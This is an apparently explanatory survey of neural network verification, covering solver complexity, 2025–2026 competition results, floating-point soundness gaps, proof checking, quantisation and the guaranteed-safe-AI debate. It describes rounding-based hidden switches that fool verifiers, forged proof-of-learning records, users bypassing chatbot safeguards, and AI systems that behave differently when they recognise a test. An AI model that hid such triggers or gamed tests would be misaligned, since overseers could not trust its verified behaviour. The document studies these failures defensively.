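A network's parameter count is a poor guide to whether a proof will succeed. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the winning tool proved all 18 properties set for it. The same tool left 77 of 200 properties undecided on two image classifiers with at most 76,000 parameters each.

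### Why no method is fast on every network

A verifier could check a ReLU network by solving an easy linear problem for each on–off pattern of its neurons. But the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Checking that many at a billion per second would take more than 10⁷³ years.

Better methods skip most of the patterns. But Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and here a solution is a counterexample to the property. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including many in scheduling and routing. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

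The hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A benchmark called SAT ReLU does the same with random 3-SAT formulas, which ask whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each. Take the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron

ReLU(c − a − b)

outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the sum of their outputs is zero exactly when the whole formula is true. However, a network's inputs can also be fractions, and setting every variable to 0.5 would make the sum zero for any formula. Two more neurons per variable prevent this:

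ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − 0.5)

This is zero when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both kinds of sum zero therefore solves the puzzle, and a proof that no such input exists shows that the puzzle has no solution. A formula with v variables and m clauses needs only m + 2v neurons, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The benchmark has 100 formulas with up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, encoded as networks of up to 700 neurons. In 2026, four tools solved all of them within a limit of about 100 seconds per formula. NNV found a solution to each of the 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove any of the other 50 unsatisfiable. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, every tool will eventually fail as the formulas get larger. The theorem doesn't imply that the networks engineers build are among the hard cases.

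It also applies only to complete methods. Incomplete ones such as interval bound propagation stay fast on large networks but return "unknown" more often. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that severe over-approximation leads to silly mistakes but that the approach works well in practice. It also describes a theorem that for any network there is another that behaves almost identically and can be verified with intervals. However, constructing this second network is likely to take exponential effort in the size of the input domain. Certified training tries to find such networks but is not guaranteed to succeed.

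### What makes a proof hard

A verifier needs to split only the undecided neurons. Suppose a neuron in the wear estimator receives z = 2x − 5. If a reading of 4 mm/s may vary by 0.2, z lies between 2.6 and 3.4 and the neuron is always on. If it may vary by 2, z lies between −1 and 7 and the neuron is undecided. With 20 undecided neurons out of 300, there are about a million on/off patterns instead of 10⁹⁰, and good bounds rule out most of the million. A larger perturbation can leave more neurons undecided and make the search far longer on the same network.

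The Relusplitter benchmark isolates this effect by making decided neurons undecided without changing what the network computes. If z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) is simply z. So is

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

but here both neurons are undecided. On a mixture of original and altered networks in 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 120 properties, PyRAT 78% and the newcomer n2v 28%.

Depth matters because errors in the bounds compound from layer to layer. If each layer made the bounds 20% wider than necessary, they would be about 3 times as wide as necessary after 6 layers, 22 times after 17 and 9,000 times after 50.

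Splitting the input range is an option only when the model has few inputs. Halving the range of each input gives 32 boxes for 5 inputs, but about 10⁹²⁵ for the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph.

A proof is also hard when the property only just holds. If the correct class always leads by at least two points, loose bounds are enough, but if its lead can shrink to 0.01, the error in the bounds has to be below 0.01. Properties that are clearly true or clearly false are easier to settle, so allowing a larger perturbation can shorten the work by making a counterexample easy to find.

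Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks that had undergone certified training, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 photographs, 6.6% of the properties stayed undecided when each colour value could change by up to 2/255, but only 1.3% when it could change by up to 8/255. The networks also differed, because each was trained for its own perturbation size. A wider network raised the undecided share to 14.3% for the smaller change but made no difference for the larger one. The 2,994 properties that timed out across all six networks took about 35 days of computing.

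### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

In the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, the organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns ten points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout scores nothing. Every benchmark has the same weight in the final ranking, however many properties it contains. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which range from 20 seconds per property for a small sentence classifier to an average of one hour for a Collins Aerospace benchmark whose network has 1.2 million inputs. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the rest form an extended track.

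Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, and one withdrew. Kaulen and colleagues report results for 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won with 1,567 of 1,600 possible points in the regular track, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and solved 2,575 of 2,699 properties (95%).

The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, scoring 2,344 of 2,400 points and solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular properties (94%). Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came a close second. PyRAT came third.

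These percentages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The small sentence classifiers alone account for 1,080 of the 3,373 properties. Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack, computes linear bounds and stops. It solved 46% of the regular properties, so nearly half of them did not need branch and bound. However, several image benchmarks were harder because their designers had removed the properties that simple bounds could prove.

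The table gives the share that α,β-CROWN solved, by proof or counterexample, on benchmarks that appeared in both years.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Properties | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu rules | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% | 100% |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% |
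| Power grids | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 69 | 91% | 99% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88% | 89% |
| Digits and small photographs (CORA) | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 65% | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 63% | 62% |

The test images can differ between years, so small changes mean little. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 properties, up from 100, on the same type of machine with the same limit of 100 seconds. That rise is probably too large to be luck. Its results on the transformers did not improve comparably.

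Two other tools reported higher shares, but both results are doubtful. In 2025 NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples to 29, so the two tools' results must conflict on at least 19 properties. The organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong when they allowed for tiny rounding errors. In 2026 ACT reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. The organisers rejected ten of ACT's answers on two other benchmarks.

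α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 of the regular properties in 2026, and 206 of these concerned image recognition. The transformers accounted for 77, CIFAR-100 for 40 and the CORA benchmark, which allows only 30 seconds per property, for 28. Of the 60 properties that Kaulen selected from his six networks to cover a range of difficulty, 22 remained unsolved. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1, no tool has produced a single proof in either year. All the solved properties there were false.

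### What the proofs cover

The 138-million-parameter network sorts photographs into a thousand classes. Each of its 18 properties covers only images close to a single photograph, so the proofs don't extend to other photographs. In the easiest cases, only one pixel may change.

The range of inputs that each property covers can be very small, as in the MetaRoom benchmark. Its networks, with up to 7.4 million parameters, recognise objects from a robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 properties in 2026. A typical property covers camera movements of up to 0.01 mm forwards or backwards, a range of 0.02 mm. It would take 50,000 such ranges to cover one metre of travel in a straight line, and more to cover other directions and rooms.

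As with the wear estimator, each added input multiplies the number of boxes needed to cover a whole operational design domain (ODD). If every input runs from 0 to 1 and each box has sides of 0.1, n inputs need 10ⁿ boxes.

| Inputs | Side of each box | Boxes needed | Time at 1,000 proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 10⁵ | under 2 minutes |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 3 × 10⁸⁹ years |
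| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 photograph) | 2/255 | about 10⁶⁴⁷³ | about 10⁶⁴⁶³ years |

The last row uses the perturbation from the transformer benchmark, where each colour value may change by 1/255 in either direction. Nearly all of those boxes contain only visual noise, but nobody has a formula that separates them from the ones that contain pictures. With boxes of side 0.1, a computer a million times faster could cover only six more inputs in the same time.

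Proofs over a complete domain exist for systems with few inputs. In 2026 three tools solved all 12 problems in the cersyve benchmark of small control systems, proving six properties and refuting six. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The lattice networks in the table have up to 67 million parameters, and their properties also cover the full input square. But these networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

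An image generator can also reduce the number of inputs. In one benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead. A second network then estimates that distance from the picture. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 properties in 2026. These properties restrict the five numbers to small ranges, so they don't cover every scene the generator can draw.

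For an engineer, a claim that someone has "verified a network with 100 million parameters" is incomplete without the number of inputs, the range over which they vary and the share of the operational design domain (ODD) those ranges cover.

### Transformers

Transformers are the type of network used in today's language models and many image classifiers. They divide the input into pieces, such as parts of words or square patches of an image. In an attention layer, every piece receives a weighted average of values computed from all the pieces. A function called softmax turns scores into these weights, which are positive and add up to 1.

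Ordinary layers multiply uncertain values by fixed weights. In attention, the weights depend on the input too, so both factors are uncertain. Suppose there are two pieces whose values each lie between 1 and 2, and whose weights p and 1 − p each lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Any weighted average of the two values lies between 1 and 2. Intervals treat the weights as unrelated and give

lower limit: 0.4·1 + 0.4·1 = 0.8

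upper limit: 0.6·2 + 0.6·2 = 2.4

The bounds are 60% too wide after one very small layer, and the next layer starts from them. Tracking the link between the weights helps, but softmax is curved, so splitting never makes the bounds exact.

The competition's two vision transformers illustrate what verifiers can now handle. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, made them shallow and narrow because full-sized ones would be too hard to verify. They have two or three layers, each with three attention heads (sets of attention weights). The team also replaced the usual normalisation, which rescales values using the current input, with a simpler kind that uses fixed numbers. The networks divide each CIFAR-10 photograph into 4 or 16 patches and classify only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. For each property, the tools had 100 seconds to prove that no change of up to 1/255 per colour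 value alters the network's answer. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 86 million parameters. That is more than 1,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these two networks. Language models are bigger still. Developers rarely publish the size of their newest systems, but GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2.3 million times as many as the larger of the two networks. It also reads up to 2,048 pieces of text at once instead of 16 patches.

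### Language models

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids this problem by verifying only a small network that classifies the output of a language model. Its two tasks are recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is a robot and recognising medical queries. The language model converts each sentence into a vector of 30 numbers. A network with 128 hidden neurons and about 4,000 parameters then sorts the vectors into two classes.

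To define a property, the designers take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and produce variants with typing errors, changed words or different phrasing. They convert all the variants into vectors and find the smallest box that contains them. The property holds if the network classifies every point in the box correctly. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662.

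A refutation is hard to interpret here, because the point in the box that violates the property may not correspond to any sentence. A proof may also fail to cover some real questions, because a question phrased in a way the designers didn't think of may have a vector outside the box. The designers suggest using verified classifiers to screen what users send to a larger model, but a proof about such a filter would not limit what the larger model writes in reply.

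Researchers are also trying to verify language models themselves. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses model checking, a technique that explores the possible runs of a system step by step. PCTL is a logic for statements about probability, such as "the chance of reaching a forbidden state within 20 steps is below 1%". The exploration has to be limited, because even ten possible continuations at each step lead to 10²⁰ different texts after 20 steps. It also starts from a particular prompt, so covering all prompts would raise the same counting problem as covering all images.

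Bound propagation would cover a range of inputs at once, but its use on language models is at an early stage. The title of *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen of the NeuralSAT team, describes it as a step "towards" a way of representing sets of values for large GPT models. NeuralSAT proved 63 of the 200 properties of the competition's small vision transformers that year.

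## What must be trusted for a proof to hold of the deployed system?

A verifier proves a property of a network stored in a file, and most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact. An aircraft or server runs a converted version of that network on a chip that rounds the result of almost every operation. The proof holds for the deployed system only if the conversion and rounding preserve that property. A proof about the learning algorithm also depends on the training program, which may contain bugs.

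### Training code

Errors in training programs are hard to notice. A model may learn slowly because of a wrong gradient, but also because of noisy data or poorly chosen settings. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a training system built inside the proof assistant Lean to address this problem. The developer states as a theorem what the program should compute and then proves it. If the program has an error, some step of the proof fails.

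Their introductory example is the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU. A programmer writes its slope as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean reduces the claim that this is correct to

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer needed. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error because both formulas give 0.5 there. At x = 2 they give 0.12 and 0.88.

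Certigrad trains models that draw random numbers as they compute, so the gradient it calculates varies from one draw to the next. Its main theorem is that the average of these gradients over all draws equals the true gradient. While proving it, Selsam and colleagues found two errors in a short piece of code that stores intermediate results for reuse. They also found that the theorem was missing conditions, such as that every node in the computation needs a unique name. A model trained with Certigrad on images of digits performed as well as one trained with TensorFlow, a standard library, and each pass through the data took 7% longer.

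The theorem assumes exact real numbers, while the program runs on rounded ones. It also assumes that Eigen, an outside library that multiplies the matrices, is correct. The axioms must be trusted too, because if a developer assumes x/x = 1 without excluding x = 0, Lean will accept a proof that 0 = 1, and from there a proof of any statement.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a much wider range of networks. It proves that its program for computing gradients returns the exact derivative if the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct. It also contains a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, so a training program can run with rounding that Lean can reason about. One step of refining a controller took about 1,212 seconds in this mode, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can use a graphics processor (GPU) instead, but the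 proof does not cover the GPU routines.

### Why a repeated run can give a different model

Computers usually train networks in single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits of each number. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), it can represent only even numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

is therefore 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer does the subtraction first. A GPU splits a long sum among many processing units, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run.

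The differences are tiny at first, but training can magnify them. In the earlier example of a non-convex loss, the distance between two runs could grow by a factor of up to 21,000 over 1,000 steps. A difference of 0.0000001 could become 0.002 after 1,000 steps and exceed 40 after 2,000. These are worst-case limits, and real runs usually stay much closer together. Still, the same code, data and random seed don't guarantee the same model. EASA's *Concept Paper* lists reproducibility among the principles that applicants should apply to their records, which include the data sets and the tools that processed them.

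### Proving that a training run took place

An authority may want evidence that the developer trained the network on the data described in the application. In a scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves the parameters at regular intervals and records which data the program used in between. An auditor picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from one saved point to the next, and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones.

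Repeated training runs differ slightly, so the auditor has to accept small mismatches, which a forger can exploit. Suppose a forger has stolen a model with one parameter, w = 10, and claims to have trained it from w = 0. The auditor accepts mismatches of up to 0.01. The forger writes down 1,001 saved points, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.01, and claims a learning rate so low that training barely moves w. When the auditor repeats the interval that starts at 3.00, w might end at 3.0001. The forger recorded 3.01, so the mismatch is 0.0099 and the interval passes.

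A tighter tolerance would only make the forger record more points, and one below the hardware's own variation would also reject honest developers. The auditor could refuse implausibly low learning rates, but the forger could then choose training data whose gradients nearly cancel.

A zero-knowledge proof uses cryptography to verify training without repeating it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the training data without revealing them. The developer then produces a proof that running the stated program on the committed data results in these parameters. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the data, and cryptographers believe that forging one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

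These proofs work with whole numbers, so the training has to use fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every value as a multiple of a small fixed step. Whole-number sums come out the same in any order, so the auditor can require an exact match. But the proof has to account for every multiplication, so producing it takes far more computation than the training. Training a fully connected network with one million weights takes about three million multiplications per example, or 300 billion for ten passes through 10,000 examples.

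Neither scheme shows that the model is good. In the earlier example, one wrongly recorded wear value moved w from 10 to 13.2. A zero-knowledge proof would correctly confirm that the program computes 13.2 from those records. Such a proof is more useful alongside a bound from Abstract Gradient Training. The bound applies to one particular training run, and the proof could show that the deployed network came from that run.

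### Networks that pass verification and fail in use

Rounding can also invalidate a proof about the finished network. Suppose a network answers "worn" when a score is positive, and computes the score as

(16,777,216 + x) − 16,777,216

for x from 0.5 to 1. In exact arithmetic the score equals x, so a verifier proves that the answer is always "worn". In single precision the first sum rounds back to 16,777,216 for every such x. The score is 0, and the network never answers "worn".

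Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that networks without such extreme numbers can fail too. They darkened an image until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just confirm that the network was robust around it, so that the worst allowed change brought two classes almost to a tie. They then added random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the allowed range, until rounding error changed the predicted class.

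This produced a misclassified image in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 images and five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers. With the Winograd method, which is fast but rounds less accurately, it did so in 32 of 64 cases. An engineer who switches to a faster routine can therefore lose a guarantee even if the weights stay the same.

Looser verifiers are partly protected because they reject borderline cases. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images, but for none of the darkened versions. But Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

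Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how far looseness protects one of the simplest methods. If a change of size 1 in the input can change the lead of the winning class by at most L, the answer is safe from changes up to ε whenever

lead > L·ε

With a lead of 3, L = 8 and ε = 0.3, the right-hand side is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, which is less than the lead, so the method issues a certificate. The program Murray examined does this calculation in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified the program.

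On ordinarily trained networks, Murray found no test image with a false certificate at the usual values of ε. Murray then altered the digit network by adding one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but the rounding errors grew about a million times. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of the certified images, a search found an allowed change that altered the network's answer. A similar alteration to a network for colour photographs produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

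Murray fixes this by requiring lead > L·ε + D, where D is a proved limit on the rounding error for every input in the range. In the example above, the certificate still holds if D is 0.1 but not if it is 0.7. The table shows the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the method certifies. The last column uses a smaller D, obtained with the help of a more precise run of the same network.

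| Images | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Letters and digits, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Letters and digits, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, so accounting for rounding is practical in single precision. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing. This is a serious limit because many neural-network chips are optimised for short number formats. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the results come from a separate Python program that has no such proof.

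### When the order of addition is the trigger

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid switches in a digit classifier that respond to the computer running it. One switch computes

1 + 1 + ... + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216

with 512 ones. From left to right the result is 512. If the large number comes first, each added 1 disappears and the result is 0, which makes the network give wrong answers.

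Szász and colleagues ran the altered networks in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size. With a variant of this switch, accuracy was 98.11% in seven environments and 0.11% in the eighth, so the network would have passed testing in any of the seven.

None of the ten verifier configurations that Szász and colleagues tried detected the switch with 512 ones, or another switch that responds to the number of digits the computer keeps. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network doesn't use it. The 512-ones switch never fired in the eight environments, but they argue that a verifier should still catch it, because it is very hard to list every order of addition that a complex system might use.

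Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch. The risk is greater when a manufacturer buys a trained network from a supplier, a practice that EASA anticipates and sets objectives for. The manufacturer can reduce the risk by fixing the order of additions within every sum on the target computer. Interval bounds that follow the same order and rounding rules are then valid for the deployed network.

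Another option is to verify the program code, since code specifies the arithmetic that a network file leaves open. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In exact arithmetic, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid, never falls as x rises, but in single precision it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. If the predicted life of a bearing must never rise with vibration, a reversal like this breaks the rule, although it may be far too small to matter in practice.

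One study tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small programs, the largest a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. Code verification is therefore not yet a practical substitute for network verifiers.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Jia and Rinard mention that Reluplex and MIPVerify both occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. In the verification competition, a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

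Ladner and colleagues describe how the competition tool ACT checks for such errors. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the resulting values lie within the limits it has computed. A value outside those limits reveals a bug.

Proving a whole verifier correct would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), because a mature verifier is a large and complex library. It is more practical for the verifier to write down its reasoning for a much smaller program, a proof checker, to inspect. Suppose a violation would require the outputs a and b of two neurons to satisfy

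a + b ≥ 5,  a ≤ 2,  2b ≤ 5

The verifier reports that this is impossible and supplies the multipliers 1 for the second condition and 0.5 for the third. The checker multiplies each condition by its multiplier and adds the results to get a + b ≤ 2 + 2.5 = 4.5, which contradicts the first condition. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. If the verifier has split neurons into cases, it supplies multipliers for each case, and the checker also confirms that no case is missing.

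*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that checking one such list is quick even with exact fractions, because the time grows only in proportion to the size of the conditions and numbers. But a hard proof can involve millions of cases, and the verifier has to store a list for each. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces the memory and checking time by deleting steps that the final proof doesn't need.

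Marabou produces proofs of this kind, but its built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out, so rounding could affect it too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a replacement whose core has been formally verified. In a trial on a small robot's navigation network, Marabou solved 90 problems and wrote the proofs in about 0.92 seconds, and both checkers accepted all of them. The developers left speeding up the new checker to future work.

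TorchLean's results suggest that strict checking can take longer and prove fewer properties. On 30 robustness properties of a digit classifier, the bounds that Lean checked proved 6 in about 14 seconds. An unchecked GPU program found bounds for 13 in about 8 seconds. George and colleagues count the additional results as proved only after Lean has repeated the calculation.

A proof checker guards against errors in the verifier's reasoning, but it can't detect that the verifier was given the wrong network. If the file given to the verifier handles the edges of an image differently from the deployed program, a correct proof about the file may not hold for the program. The checker also doesn't solve the rounding problem, as Murray's false certificates from a formally verified program show.

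### Conversion and quantisation

Engineers often export a trained network by running it once and recording the operations. Suppose the wear estimator adds a correction at readings above 8 mm/s, but the recorded run uses a reading of 5 mm/s. The exported file then lacks the correction. If engineers verify that file but deploy the original code, the proof doesn't establish how the deployed system behaves above 8 mm/s, where wear is most serious.

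Quantisation changes a model's weights by rounding each one to a whole number of fixed steps, which saves memory and lets simpler hardware do the arithmetic. If eight bits have to cover weights from −38.1 to 38.1, the available values are 0.3 apart. An estimator with w = 8.8 then becomes one with w = 8.7.

This small change can break a proved rule. At 8 mm/s the original estimator reports 70.4% wear, which meets the required minimum of 70%, but the quantised one reports 69.6%. The quantised estimator violates the rule only between 8 and about 8.05 mm/s, and its estimates stay within one percentage point of the original's from 0 to 10 mm/s. Its average error on a test set would hardly change, and the set might contain no readings in the range where the rule fails.

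Objective IMP-06 covers preserving the model's properties. EASA expects the applicant to start by listing those properties, and to take the agreed performance measures and tolerances into account. A separate objective, IMP-08, covers repeating the performance test on the converted model. In the example, an applicant who lists the 70% rule would have to check it again, but one who lists only average accuracy would find nothing wrong.

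One way to do so is to verify the converted model directly. Whole-number arithmetic makes this easier in one respect, because the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as no sum exceeds the largest number the chip can store. Jia and Rinard point out that a quantised network can obtain exact results even from floating-point hardware. If every correct result is a multiple of 0.01 and the hardware's error is always below 0.005, a computed value of 3.4203 must stand for 3.42, and rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. However, rounding inside the network turns linear functions into step functions, which gives the verifier more cases to distinguish.

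The alternative is equivalence checking, which compares the two models. Since quantisation changes almost every output slightly, the aim is to prove that the difference stays within a limit. As with the paired copies used for monotonicity, the verifier has to track the shared input x through both networks. In the example, the difference is

8.8x − 8.7x = 0.1x

which lies between 0.8 and 1.0 for readings from 8 to 10.

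A proved limit on the difference between the trained and converted models lets engineers transfer earlier proofs that had enough margin. If the trained model always reports at least 71% above 8 mm/s and the converted one differs by at most 1 point, the converted one reports at least 70%. The estimator with w = 8.8 has a margin of only 0.4 points at 8 mm/s, so its proof doesn't transfer. For a classifier, if conversion changes no score by more than 2 points, the answer stays the same wherever the winning class leads by more than 4 points.

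Murray notes that existing methods for comparing a network with its quantised version assume that both run in exact arithmetic. If either uses floating-point numbers once deployed, engineers also have to bound its rounding error. Like other local proofs, a comparison near one test input holds only for inputs close to it.

Finally, the hardware must be trusted. Under EASA's Objective IMP-07, applicants should identify how the software and hardware used for training, including the mathematical libraries, differ from those used to verify the inference model, and assess the effects. EASA waives this objective if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. EASA's existing hardware guidance covers custom and programmable chips but not GPU-specific features, such as operations whose timing can vary from run to run. EASA expects to need specific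 guidance for these features.

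## Could such proofs be given for general-purpose AI models?

Verifiers still fail on many properties of transformers far smaller than the models behind chatbots. A proof about a chatbot would also need a specification, and "do no harm" is even harder to write as a formula than "contains a pedestrian". Some researchers nevertheless think general-purpose models could come with proofs. Most of their proposals involve proving something about what the model does or plans to do, rather than about its weights.

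### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the fullest version of the argument:

1. Advanced AI systems will be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants, so developers should have to show that the risk stays below a stated limit.
2. Tests alone can't show this.
3. A guarantee therefore needs a mathematical account of what the system does to the world, and a proof that those effects are acceptable.
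4. Researchers can build such accounts and proofs well enough to be useful, partly with the help of AI.

The case against relying on tests is that testers can miss faults that determined attackers later find. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also predict a system's behaviour in use only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. That condition fails when circumstances change, or when a system recognises a test and behaves differently. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

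The guarantee has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The aircraft rule φ3 needed no world model because it only relates a network's inputs to its outputs. Harm comes from the effects of those outputs, so a proof about harm has to cover them too.

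Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Among world models, a black-box simulator trained on data ranks low. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. They accept only verifiers that can at least quantify how much of the range of possible cases remains unchecked.

### Checking the plan instead of the network

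Suppose an AI system plans which power stations a town should run for the next hour. In the world model, demand will be between 900 and 1,100 megawatts, and at most one station, supplying up to 200 megawatts, may fail. The specification requires supply to cover demand. The AI proposes running stations with a total output of 1,350 megawatts. In the worst case, a failure leaves 1,150 megawatts, which is more than the highest possible demand of 1,100, so the plan meets the specification.

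The check takes one subtraction and one comparison, however many parameters the planner has and however it found the plan. A core feature of Dalrymple and colleagues' approach is that the verifier must approve every output before it can affect the world. The AI itself can remain a black box. Checking outputs avoids the size limits on network verifiers, but it makes the proof depend on how accurately the town is described.

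### Can anyone model the world accurately enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the position paper, describes Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the two most substantive critiques.

The critics mainly object that a proof applies to symbols and not to the things they stand for. If a heatwave pushes demand in the town to 1,200 megawatts and a station fails, the town loses power even though the proof was correct. Engineers know enough about power demand to allow for a heatwave, but other cases are much harder. The position paper's examples include an AI system that approves a DNA sequence for manufacture only if the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. The system's world model would have to link molecular structures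 to disease. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has trillions of more complicated cells. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Defenders reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is proved safe for n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

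(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.0001, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Agustín Martínez Suñé argues, in reply to critics, that the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero because the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

This answers the objection about demanding certainty, but someone still has to determine ε. For a world model learned from data, ε would come from tests, which have the same weaknesses that led to the demand for a proof. Accurate predictions aren't enough to ensure safety either. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) points out that errors in the system's observations, memory or evaluation of plans can also lead to unsafe decisions.

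People are harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could produce such an over-approximation of human psychology. If the set includes every possible reaction to a chatbot's answer, no answer is provably safe, but if it leaves some reactions out, the proof depends on evidence that nobody will react in those ways.

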